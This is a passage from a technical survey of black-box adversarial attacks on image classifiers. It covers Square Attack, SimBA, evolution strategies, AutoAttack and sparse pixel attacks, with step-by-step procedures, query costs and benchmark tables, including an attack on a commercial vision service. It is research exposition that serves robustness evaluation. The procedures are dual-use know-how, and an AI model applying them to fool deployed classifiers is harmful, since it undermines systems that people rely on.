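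The label also affects how to interpret a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues name SignHunter as the best score-based attack in their gradient estimation category and Square Attack as the best in random search. If SignHunter is reclassified as discrete search, both leading attacks compare perturbations at the vertices, and the gradient estimation category loses its strongest entry.

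## Random search with square patches

The parsimonious attack and SignHunter both divide the image in advance and then work through the pieces, whereas Square Attack has no fixed pieces or order. Andriushchenko and colleagues based it on random search, a method from 1963 that proposes a random change and keeps it only if the result improves. Random search needs no gradient and no record of earlier gains, so designing the attack mostly means choosing which random changes to propose.

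### The procedure under an ℓ∞ constraint

The attacker starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe, a coin flip in each colour channel decides whether the values go up or down by ε. One query measures the margin loss of the striped image. The attacker then repeats four steps:

1. Look up the current side length of the square in a schedule.
2. Pick a random position, with every position that fits inside the image equally likely.
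3. Flip one coin per colour channel, and set all of that channel's values in the square to ε above or ε below the original image.
4. Query the classifier. Keep the change if the margin loss has fallen, and otherwise restore the old values.

The search stops when the classifier first returns a wrong label. Every image the attacker sends is a vertex of the ℓ∞ box, except where a pixel is so close to black or white that clipping shortens the change.

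The attacker chooses one setting, the share of the image that the first square covers. On ImageNet it is 5%. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the schedule halves the area eight times. On the 299 × 299 images of Inception v3, this gives the following sizes:

| Queries | Share of the image in one square | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 5% | 67 |
| 10–50 | 2.5% | 47 |
| 50–200 | 1.25% | 33 |
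| 200–1,000 | 0.63% | 24 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 0.31% | 17 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 0.16% | 12 |
| 4,000–6,000 | 0.08% | 8 |
| 6,000–8,000 | 0.04% | 6 |
| after 8,000 | 0.02% | 4 |

The parsimonious attack shrinks its blocks at a similar pace, but they lie on a grid and each covers a single colour channel. A freely placed 33-pixel square has 71,289 possible positions, while a grid of such squares has only 81 cells. If the gradient changes sign halfway across a grid cell, the effects of the two halves offset each other until the attacker splits the cell. A freely placed square can lie on one side of the boundary.

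Square Attack can also revise an earlier choice at any time, because a new square can paint over part of an old one. The parsimonious attack can undo a choice only during deletion or after a split.

However, random placement covers the image unevenly, whereas a sweep over a grid tests every block. On average, the 150 squares that the attacker tries between queries 50 and 200 miss about 10% of the pixels in the middle of the image but about 22% of all pixels, because fewer of the possible positions cover a pixel near the border.

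### Why squares, and why one colour

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the shape by looking at a network's first layer. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Each filter multiplies the *s* × *s* pixels beneath it by fixed weights $w_{ij}$ and adds up the results. If an attacker changes the pixels in some patch by at most ε, the filter's output at one position changes by at most

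$$\epsilon\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{in the patch}}|w_{ij}| .$$

This bound is largest when the whole filter window lies inside the patch, so the best patch of a given area is the one that contains the most complete windows. For $s \times s$ filters, a rectangle of *a* × *b* pixels contains $(a-s+1)(b-s+1)$ windows, and the paper proves that a square, or the rectangular shape closest to one, contains the most. With 36 pixels and 3 × 3 filters, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle 10 and a 2 × 18 strip none. Pixels scattered over the image usually contain none either.

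The argument concerns only an upper bound, which is reached only when the sign of each change matches the sign of the weight that multiplies it. A patch of one colour changes the output by ε times the sum of the weights. That sum is zero for a filter that detects edges by subtracting one side of its window from the other, so such a filter responds only at the patch's border. The argument therefore supports compact patches but gives no reason to fill them with a single colour. It also does not strongly favour squares over moderately long rectangles. For the 7 × 7 filters in the first layer of ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, a 25 × 100 rectangle contains only 8% fewer complete windows than a 50 × 50 square.

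The argument for using a single colour in each square is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, which Bandits also exploits. Suppose all the gradient entries in a 25 × 25 patch of one channel are equal and the loss is linear. If the attacker shifts every pixel in the same direction, the loss changes by 625 times the effect of one pixel. If the attacker chooses each pixel's direction at random, most of the effects cancel and the change is typically about 20 times the effect of one pixel.

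### A convergence theorem for a different attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a form of random search converges. Let $g$ be the loss that the attacker wants to lower, $x_t$ the image after $t$ steps and $\delta_t$ the proposed change, which is equally likely to point either way. Because the attacker rejects every change that raises the loss, the expected progress in one step satisfies

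$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x_t)-g(x_{t+1})\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big|\langle\nabla g(x_t),\delta_t\rangle\big|-\tfrac{L}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|_2^2 ,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. The first term is the gain from moves that happen to point downhill, and the second is the loss from curvature. If the proposals overlap enough with every possible gradient direction, and the steps are short enough, the loss keeps falling until the gradient is small. Over $T$ steps, the smallest expected gradient length shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

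Square Attack's own proposals don't meet the overlap condition. Suppose the gradient alternates in sign like a chessboard. A 2 × 2 square of one colour then always covers two positive and two negative entries, and its effect on a linear loss is exactly zero. (The formula printed in the paper, $(-1)^{kl}$ for row $k$ and column $l$, describes a pattern in which the four entries add up to 2. The chessboard, $(-1)^{k+l}$, gives the zero that the proof needs.)

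The condition does hold for a variant that chooses the sign of the change independently at random for each value in the square and lets squares wrap around the image's border. Even for this variant, the theorem leaves out the ℓ∞ constraint and assumes a smooth loss, which rules out networks with the commonly used ReLU units. The theorem also assumes steps that shrink as $T$ grows, whereas the attack always moves a value by the full 2ε.

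The most serious omission is the box constraint. On a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so it doesn't shrink even at the corner of the box that the attacker wants to reach. A guarantee of reaching a point with a small gradient is therefore little help in predicting how good a corner the attack will find.

### Separating the causes

Experiments better explain why the attack works. Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one part of it at a time and attacked a normally trained ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. In the table, "independent" means the sign of each value is chosen by a separate coin flip, and "one per channel" means all the chosen pixels in a colour channel share a sign. Every variant fooled the network on all the images.

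| Pixels changed in one step | Signs | Starting image | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | independent | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered | independent | random noise | 393 | 132 |
| scattered | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | independent | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
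| rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per channel | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square reduces the mean number of queries from 401 to 153, even when the signs are independent. If the loss were linear, grouping wouldn't help, because the expected gain from random signs would depend on the size of the gradient entries, not their location. The improvement therefore suggests that neighbouring pixels interact, which is the subject of the filter argument.

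Using one sign per channel instead of independent signs for each pixel reduces the mean number of queries from 153 to 73 for squares, but only from 401 to 339 for scattered pixels. This fits the idea that gradients are similar mainly at neighbouring pixels. The square variant with independent signs has a convergence guarantee, but it needs about twice as many queries as the single-sign variant, which has none.

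Starting from stripes helps mostly on easy images. It reduces the median from 26 to 11 and the mean from 91 to 73. Neither the filter argument nor the gradient argument explains why vertical stripes do better than horizontal ones. The difference is probably real, because the full attack's mean was 72 with a standard deviation of 2 over ten runs with different random seeds.

On the same network, Bandits needs 727 queries on average and SignHunter 129. The crudest variant in the table, with scattered pixels, independent signs and a random start, needs 393. It searches vertices without using any knowledge of images, yet its mean is 46% lower than that of Bandits, which reuses earlier estimates and groups pixels into tiles. The medians are almost the same (132 and 136), so the advantage comes from the harder images. Better-shaped moves and the striped start reduce the mean by a further factor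 of five. SignHunter, which also searches vertices and flips neighbouring values together, falls between the crudest and best variants. The choice of moves therefore matters more than the restriction to vertices.

Square Attack also differs from Bandits in its loss function, since it uses the margin and Bandits normally uses cross-entropy. The margin depends on the strongest rival class, so lowering it tends to push the image towards the nearest boundary. According to *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), Square Attack loses this guidance and drifts when it uses cross-entropy instead.

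### SimBA: steps that the attacker never revisits

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, had already shown that a very simple random method could be effective. Their attack, SimBA, starts with a set of directions at right angles to each other. The attacker picks one at random, adds a fixed step in that direction to the image, and keeps the change if the probability of the true class falls. If it doesn't, the attacker tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, leaves the image unchanged. The attacker never uses the same direction twice. Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

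The directions can be single colour values or low-frequency waves across the picture. On ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the probability of the true class for 98% of the waves but only 73% of the single values. If the loss were linear, one of the two would work for any direction that affects the loss at all, so the failures come from curvature. In untargeted attacks, the waves needed a median of 582 queries, against 944 for single values. In targeted attacks, the waves failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while single values succeeded on all of them. Broad changes take fewer queries on most images but can't be combined into every perturbation, which is also why the block attacks move on to smaller blocks.

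SimBA's directions are at right angles to each other, so $T$ accepted steps of size $a$ produce a perturbation of Euclidean length exactly $a\sqrt T$. SimBA therefore suits an ℓ2 constraint. With its usual step of 0.2, the perturbation reaches a length of 5 after 625 accepted steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA's success rate stops rising once the perturbation reaches their limit, because the attacker can't undo a poor early step to make room for a better one. Square Attack avoids this by overwriting old squares with new ones.

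Guo and colleagues also tested SimBA on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned only its top labels and their scores. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the three labels that the service had ranked highest. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries per image. They quote a price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so 5,000 queries cost $7.50.

### Evolution strategies over tiles

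*Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) keeps the fixed tiles of Bandits and searches over them with evolution strategies. These methods draw candidates from a probability distribution and move the distribution towards the candidates that score well. NES is also an evolution strategy, but Meunier and colleagues use the candidates directly instead of estimating a gradient from them.

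The simplest of these methods, the (1+1) strategy, keeps one solution and tries one random change at a time. If the result is at least as good, the strategy adopts it and doubles the typical size of the next change. If not, it divides that size by $2^{1/4}$. Four failures therefore cancel one success, and the size settles where about one attempt in five succeeds. A more complex method, CMA-ES, also learns which tiles should change together.

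Meunier and colleagues apply these methods to two versions of the problem. In the continuous version, each tile changes by $\epsilon\tanh(\tau)$, where τ can be any real number, so the change can take any value strictly between −ε and +ε. In the discrete version, each tile changes by either +ε or −ε, and the strategy adjusts the probability of each.

On Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, the best discrete setting needed a median of 20 queries and had a success rate of 97.7%. The median is low partly because a single random pattern of tiles at ±ε already fools the network on many images. Continuous CMA-ES needed a median of 259 queries but had a success rate of 99.2%.

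In targeted attacks, the discrete version succeeded on 64.2% of images and continuous CMA-ES on all of them. Meunier and colleagues attribute the discrete version's lower success in the untargeted test to its restriction to corners. That can't be the main reason for its targeted failures, because the parsimonious attack also searches corners and succeeded on every image in the targeted test. The problem seems to be how the discrete version adjusts its probabilities.

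### Results on three ImageNet networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on three normally trained networks, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries used by successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
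| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722, 237 | – | – |
| Evolution strategy, continuous (CMA-ES) | 0.8%, 630, 259 | 0.0%, 270, 143 | 0.1%, 219, 107 |
| Evolution strategy, discrete | 2.3%, 424, 20 | 1.2%, 417, 20 | 0.5%, 211, 2 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

Square Attack has the lowest mean query count on all three networks, and no attack has a lower failure rate. On VGG-16 its median is a single query, so the stripes alone fool the network on at least half of the images. The discrete evolution strategy has a slightly lower median on Inception v3, but it fails on 2.3% of images there and needs more than twice as many queries on average.

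Andriushchenko and colleagues took the figure of 722 queries for the parsimonious attack from Moon and colleagues' paper, which used a different copy of Inception v3 and different images. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, warn against comparing results across papers. Their example compares a 100% success rate for an attack with no limit on the perturbation with 92.2% for Square Attack, which has a limit. Here the copied figure makes little difference to the comparison, because Meunier and colleagues measured 702 queries, with a success rate of 98.4%, when they reran the parsimonious attack on the PyTorch network that Square Attack also targeted.

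The loss function is a bigger concern. The copied results for the parsimonious attack and the evolution strategies come from runs with cross-entropy. When Meunier and colleagues switched to a margin between probabilities, one (1+1) strategy's mean fell from 510 queries to 347 and its success rate rose from 97.3% to 98.8%. The means for the discrete strategy rose slightly. A margin loss might therefore have narrowed Square Attack's lead over some of its rivals, though 347 queries is still well above Square Attack's mean of 197.

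The code for the Bandits baseline selected the images to attack without first normalising their colours as the networks expected, so it selected the wrong set. After Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed this, Bandits' failure rate on VGG-16 fell from the published 8.4% to 2.0%.

In targeted attacks on Inception v3, Square Attack succeeded on every image with a mean of 4,584 queries, compared with 6,662 for continuous CMA-ES and 7,184 for the parsimonious attack. For this task, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss, which compares the target class with the highest-scoring other class, with cross-entropy loss. With 1,000 classes, the highest-scoring other class can keep changing during the search, and they suspect that the changes made to the image against each one then cancel each other.

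The attack needs many more queries and fails more often when the perturbation budget is smaller. At ε = 4/255, the mean number of queries on ResNet-50 rises from 73 to 652, and the failure rate on Inception v3 rises from 0.3% to 5.4%.

The size of the first square matters less. On ResNet-50, the mean query count stayed below 140 with first squares covering 1.25% to 40% of the image. The authors still adjusted the size to the task, using 1% for targeted attacks on ImageNet and 30% or more for ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

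Search methods have since become the usual examples of efficient score-based attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls gradient estimation the early approach and names Square Attack and SignHunter as later search methods that are highly query-efficient.

### A place in the standard robustness test

Evaluators now use Square Attack most often in tests where they have full access to the network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that needed no tuning, because many defences had looked strong only against badly configured attacks. Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Three of them use gradients. Two of these are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and the third, FAB,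 looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth attack is a single run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein include Square Attack in AutoAttack for variety. A defence can make gradients useless without making the network robust, and random search doesn't depend on gradients. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB fooled the network on no images, the better of the two PGD versions left it with 32.3% robust accuracy, and Square Attack left it with 20.4%. The defence's own paper had claimed 52.4%. Square Attack also matched or beat each of the three white-box attacks on all nine MNIST networks in the study.

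Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four attacks in the ensemble on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. It left the network from Mądry's group with 53.1% robust accuracy, while the stronger PGD version left 44.3% and the whole ensemble 44.0%. Removing Square Attack would hardly have changed the result for this network.

SignHunter had reduced accuracy to 47.2% in that group's public CIFAR-10 challenge, with the same budget and number of queries. If the two networks are the same, as their similar white-box results suggest, SignHunter was clearly the stronger attack there. Oe and colleagues likewise found the parsimonious attack slightly ahead of Square Attack on most of their newer ImageNet networks. This may be because adversarially trained networks are close to linear, so an orderly sweep sets most signs correctly in one pass, while random squares miss some areas and repeat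 others. But Square Attack was stronger on the MNIST network from Mądry's group, where it reduced accuracy to 88.6% with 5,000 queries, compared with 91.5% for SignHunter.

Square Attack does not fully protect against misleading gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) points out that black-box attacks can be weak against ensembles that choose among their networks at random.

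AutoAttack was still the usual test in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, and *VanillaBench* (2026) takes AutoAttack scores from that leaderboard for 186 robust networks, none published after 2024. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs the full ensemble on 1,024 images per network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, which posed no threat to the networks tested, but keeps Square Attack and the two PGD versions. Square Attack's place in AutoAttack has also made it a default choice elsewhere, and is the reason *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) gives for including it among 11 black-box attacks.

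## Choosing which few pixels to change

The attacks described so far may change every pixel a little. In a sparse attack, which works under an ℓ0 constraint, the attacker may change only *k* pixels but can give each of them any colour. The changes are often visible as bright or dark specks, though a person would still recognise the picture. The attacker has to find the right pixels as well as the right values.

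### Why small steps are a poor guide

A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels, and there are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them. The attack must also choose a colour for each pixel. If the loss is roughly linear, the best colour is at a corner of the colour cube, where each channel is either 0 or 1, as with the ℓ∞ box. That leaves eight colours per pixel (black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow), or about 10¹⁸ combinations for every set of 20 pixels.

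If the whole loss were linear, a white-box attacker could solve the problem at once. The gradient would give each pixel's best colour and its effect, and the attacker would take the *k* pixels with the largest effects. Real networks are not linear over such large changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) puts a bound on the error. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the margin loss at pixel $i$, $v$ the change to its three colour values, and $\lambda_i$ a limit on how fast the gradient changes as the pixel does. The true change in the margin, Δ*m*, then satisfies

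$$|\Delta m-\langle g_i,v\rangle|\ \le\ \tfrac{\lambda_i}{2}\|v\|_2^2\ \le\ \tfrac{3}{2}\lambda_i .$$

The predicted effect grows in proportion to the size of the change, but the possible error grows with the square of that size. Changing a pixel's values by 1 instead of 0.05 makes the predicted effect 20 times larger and the possible error 400 times larger.

The limit on the number of changed pixels also makes gradient methods harder to use. The average of two permitted ℓ∞ perturbations is also permitted, but the average of two perturbations that change separate sets of 20 pixels changes 40. An ℓ0 version of PGD therefore has to cut its result back to *k* pixels after each step, which discards most of the gradient update.

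### Early searches

Black-box attacks that change only a few pixels predate ZOO. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, began by changing one randomly chosen pixel at a time. On CIFAR-10, almost 80% of the pixels they tried could each cause a misclassification when changed alone, but only when set to values far outside the range of a real image.

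Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's second attack, a local search, produces valid images. It tests a random tenth of the pixels with one query each, then changes the five that look most useful. Each later round tests only the pixels in squares ten pixels wide around the last five changed, for up to 150 rounds in total. On a 224 × 224 image, the first round takes about 5,000 queries and each later round up to 500, so a full run could take about 80,000. They reported running times and the share of pixels changed, but not query totals.

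The search raised one CIFAR-10 network's error rate from 11.7% to 97.6% by changing about 38 pixels per image. FGSM raised the same network's error rate to 70.7%. On another network, FGSM did not succeed on any image, which suggests that the baseline was faulty more than that the network was robust.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, studied the strictest case, *k* = 1, where only one pixel may change. They used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and creates new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third. A new candidate replaces an old one if it scores better. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the population as 400 lists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour.

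Changing one pixel could move 68.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images to at least one wrong class, compared with 16.0% of ImageNet images. For small images, an evolutionary search does not use many fewer queries than an exhaustive one. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so testing the eight corner colours (each RGB channel at its minimum or maximum) at every pixel takes 8,192 queries. Differential evolution with 400 candidates per generation uses about as many in 20 generations.

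### Sparse-RS: random swaps

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, adapted the random search behind Square Attack to sparse constraints. The attacker starts by choosing *k* pixels at random, giving each a random corner colour, and measuring the loss. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Pick some of the changed pixels at random and restore their original colours.
2. Pick the same number of unchanged pixels at random and give each a random corner colour.
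3. Query the classifier, and keep the swap only if the loss falls.

The share of pixels swapped at each step starts high and shrinks on a fixed schedule. Its starting value is the only setting the attacker has to choose. Pixels that stay in the set keep their colours, so every query tests a complete candidate with *k* changed pixels.

Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on 224 × 224 ImageNet images, which have 50,176 pixels. With *k* = 150, it fooled a VGG network on every image the network had classified correctly, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. The table shows the results with *k* = 50, or 0.1% of the pixels. The percentages are misclassification rates under attack over all images, including those the network got wrong beforehand.

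| Attack | What guides it | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adapted to ℓ0 | true gradient | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| PGD adapted to ℓ0 | estimated gradient, 10,000 queries | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| Changing the pixels with the largest gradients | true gradient | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| Changing the pixels with the largest gradients | estimated gradient, 10,000 queries | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| CornerSearch, an earlier sparse attack | scores, 600,000 queries | 82.0% | 72.0% |
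| Sparse-RS | scores, 10,000 queries | 98.2% | 95.8% |

Sparse-RS beats the better gradient estimation attack by 37 points on VGG and 44 on ResNet-50. These gaps are much larger than those between discrete search and Bandits under ℓ∞. Sparse-RS also beats both attacks that use the true gradient. The attack that picks the pixels with the largest gradients did slightly better with an estimated gradient than with the true one, which suggests that the gradient is a poor guide to changes of this size.

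Sparse-RS has a smaller lead when the limit applies to single colour values instead of whole pixels. With a limit of 50 values, it reached 92.8% on VGG, against 89.6% for the best of seven white-box attacks. Most of those seven are at a disadvantage in this test because they look for the smallest successful perturbation instead of making full use of a fixed limit.

Croce and colleagues explain why random swaps can be efficient with a linear classifier that has *d* yes-or-no features. Changing a feature then leaves only one possible value. Suppose that the attacker would be satisfied with any *k* of the *m* most useful features and swaps one feature at a time. If $i$ of the chosen features are already among those *m*, a swap makes progress when it drops one of the other $k-i$ and adds one of the $m-i$ useful features not yet chosen. The expected number of queries is

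$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{k(d-k)}{(k-i)(m-i)} .$$

With *d* = 50,176 and *k* = 50, an attacker using random swaps needs about 24,500 queries to find 50 features that all rank in the top 500, but only about 2,300 to find 50 in the top 5,000. Measuring every feature separately would take more than 50,000 queries. Random swaps therefore need few queries when many different sets of pixels are good enough, and the low query counts on ImageNet suggest that this is usually the case.

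Croce and colleagues also tested square patches, whose position and contents the attacker chooses. Their Patch-RS attack fooled VGG on 87.8% of images with a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, while 150 scattered pixels had fooled it on every image. Grouping changes into squares helps under ℓ∞, where the attacker can use as many squares as needed. Here the number of changed pixels is limited, and grouping them makes the attack less effective because one patch can't cover several sensitive places.

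The true gradient is more useful for patches than for scattered pixels. A white-box patch attack succeeded on 98.3% of images, but on 55.1% when it estimated the gradient from queries.

### BruSLe: learning which pixels matter

Sparse-RS does not record which swaps have failed or which pixels have proved useful. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) records both. It also simplifies the choice of colours. Before the search begins, the attacker draws a random corner colour for every position in the image. Any pixel the search selects always gets the colour drawn for its position.

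The attacker now only has to choose a set of pixels. Each pixel has one possible new colour instead of eight, so for 20 pixels the number of candidates falls by a factor of 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸. However, some sensitive pixels will get an unhelpful colour that the attacker cannot correct. Large images have many other pixels to choose from, which may be why Vo and colleagues found the simplification especially effective on ImageNet.

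During the search, the attacker counts how often each pixel has been part of the perturbation and how often removing it raised the loss. If removing a pixel often raises the loss, the pixel probably matters, so the attacker becomes more likely to keep it. (The paper's formula for the second count swaps adding and removing, but the text describes it correctly.) The attacker uses the counts to update a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities, and draws the pixels to keep using the resulting probabilities.

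When choosing new pixels, the attacker favours positions where the drawn colour differs most from the original. A white pixel on a dark background changes the image more than a white pixel on snow, so it is more likely to affect the score. As in Sparse-RS, the number of pixels replaced at each step shrinks over time.

Vo and colleagues report that, within 10,000 queries, BruSLe succeeds more often than Sparse-RS and changes fewer pixels. In one of their examples, changing 80 pixels was enough to make two ResNet-based classifiers label a minibus as a warplane, while fooling a vision transformer took 220. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still treats BruSLe as the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks.

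### GreedyPixel: all eight sign patterns

GreedyPixel, which Wang and colleagues restricted to changes of ±ε, visits pixels one at a time in an order derived from a surrogate model. Without querying the target, the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient, sums its absolute values over each pixel's three channels, and sorts the pixels by that sum, from largest to smallest.

For each pixel in turn, the attacker tries all eight ways of raising or lowering its three colour values by ε. The attacker keeps the best of the eight if it lowers the margin loss. A full pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 queries, while a pass over a 224 × 224 image takes 401,408. The attack stops as soon as the label changes, so on easy images it leaves most pixels unchanged.

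If the loss is nearly linear, the attacker needs fewer than eight queries per pixel. The loss of the current image is already known, so three more queries, one for each channel, would reveal all three signs. Using eight helps only if the channels affect each other, but the queries can run in parallel, which reduces the running time.

After one pass, changing a single pixel may still lower the loss, because changes to later pixels can alter the best choice for earlier ones. Wang and colleagues say that one pass is enough to rule this out, but the attacker can be sure only after a full pass that changes no pixels.

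With ε = 4/255 and at most 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel fooled a normally trained CIFAR-10 network on every image. It needed 1,997 queries on average, enough to visit about 250 pixels. On ImageNet it succeeded on 84.7% of images against VGG-19, 60.0% against ResNet-50 and 37.8% against a vision transformer. There, 20,000 queries were enough to visit only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in each image. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 400,000 queries, the success rate on ResNet-50 rose to 99.9%, with a mean of about 23,000 queries.

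Square Attack uses far fewer queries at this budget, averaging 652 on a ResNet-50. GreedyPixel's advantage is that its changes are harder to see. In a test with 30 participants, viewers judged 49 of its 50 ImageNet examples indistinguishable from the originals.

To measure how much the surrogate helps, Wang and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they changed only the order of the pixels. In the table's averages, each failure counts as 20,000 queries.

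| Order of the pixels | CIFAR-10, mean queries | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, success rate | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,220 | 54.9% | 14,149 |
| Gradient of a surrogate | 1,997 | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| Gradient of the target itself | 1,510 | 86.1% | 7,826 |

The surrogate reduces the number of queries by 10% on CIFAR-10 and raises the success rate by five percentage points on ImageNet. Most of the attack's effectiveness therefore comes from querying the target. The target's own gradient would help much more than the surrogate does.

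When the size of each change was unlimited, GreedyPixel had a slightly higher success rate than BruSLe. It fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 100% of images with a mean of 318 queries, compared with 98.7% and 367 for BruSLe. On ResNet-50, GreedyPixel succeeded on 99.9% of images with a mean of 980 queries, and BruSLe on 98.0% with 913. The comparison is uneven because BruSLe could change only 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet, while GreedyPixel had no such limit. GreedyPixel's query counts correspond to visiting about 40 and 122 pixels.

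### STROKE: thin rectangles

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) searches over thin, single-colour rectangles that look like scratches or pen marks. The search varies each rectangle's position, angle and colour but keeps its length and width fixed. In the main untargeted tests, the rectangles are 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide.

The attacker first builds a set of strokes. For each new stroke, the attacker tries 25 random candidates with one query each and keeps the one that leaves the true class with the lowest probability. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, the attacker stops adding strokes and instead removes one at a time and tries 25 replacements for it. The attacker keeps a replacement only if it improves on the removed stroke.

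Covering 2% of a 224 × 224 image takes about 21 strokes of 24 × 2 pixels if they don't overlap, or roughly 525 queries. Refinement helps more when the attacker can change less of the image. In a separate test on ResNet-50 with strokes of 18 × 2 pixels, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage, and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%.

Gupta and colleagues reran two patch attacks, Patch-RS and IMPACT, on the same ResNet-50, images and hardware. Both were limited to 10,000 queries and about 2% of the image area. IMPACT uses an evolutionary search to design several irregular patches. The query counts include failed attacks, each counted as 10,000 queries.

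| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE needs only slightly fewer queries than IMPACT, but it runs about 100 times faster. The broader comparison on three networks is less reliable, because Gupta and colleagues copied the baseline results from the IMPACT paper. It also contains STROKE's weakest results. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 at 2% coverage, STROKE succeeded on 43.0% of images within 10,000 queries, compared with 57.8% for IMPACT.

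The limits on area are not equally strict either. STROKE stops adding strokes when the average coverage over the batch reaches the threshold, and this average includes images that it has already fooled with only a few strokes. If 80% of the images stop at 0.2% coverage, the other 20% could reach 4.2% before the average reaches 1%, unless a separate cap on the number of strokes stops them first. The hardest images may therefore get much more than the nominal area, which would inflate the success rate.

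Changing scattered pixels still takes much less area than drawing strokes. Sparse-RS fooled a VGG network on every image by changing 0.3% of the pixels, with a mean of 171 queries. On a similar network, STROKE needed a mean of 231 queries to change a nominal 1% of the pixels. Restricting the changes to strokes makes sense if the attacker wants marks that could pass for scratches, but it doesn't make the search easier than choosing pixels freely.

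### What a true gradient would add

In the Sparse-RS experiments, random swaps beat attacks that use the true gradient, but GreedyPixel improved greatly when given the target's gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* examines how much the gradient can help a sparse search. Its attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), is white-box, so a score-based attacker can't use it.

The paper treats every sparse attack as a local search that combines a way of proposing the next set of pixels with a rule for accepting or rejecting it. Sparse-RS proposes pixels at random and accepts only improvements. Sparse PGD, the leading white-box attack with a fixed number of pixels, follows the gradient and accepts every step.

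An additive model shows how much the acceptance rule matters when the gradient is uninformative. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, and each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount when changed. The attacker may change 20 pixels and succeeds once 10 of the changed pixels are helpful. If the attacker swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements, the formula from the Sparse-RS analysis applies again. Finding the first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps, going from nine to ten takes about 45, and finding all ten takes about 300.

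An attacker who accepts every move loses this progress. Each set of 20 pixels then succeeds with a probability of at most

$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10}\approx 1.4\times10^{-8},$$

or one success in about 7 × 10⁷ steps. The example assumes that the gradient is useless, and a real one may not be.

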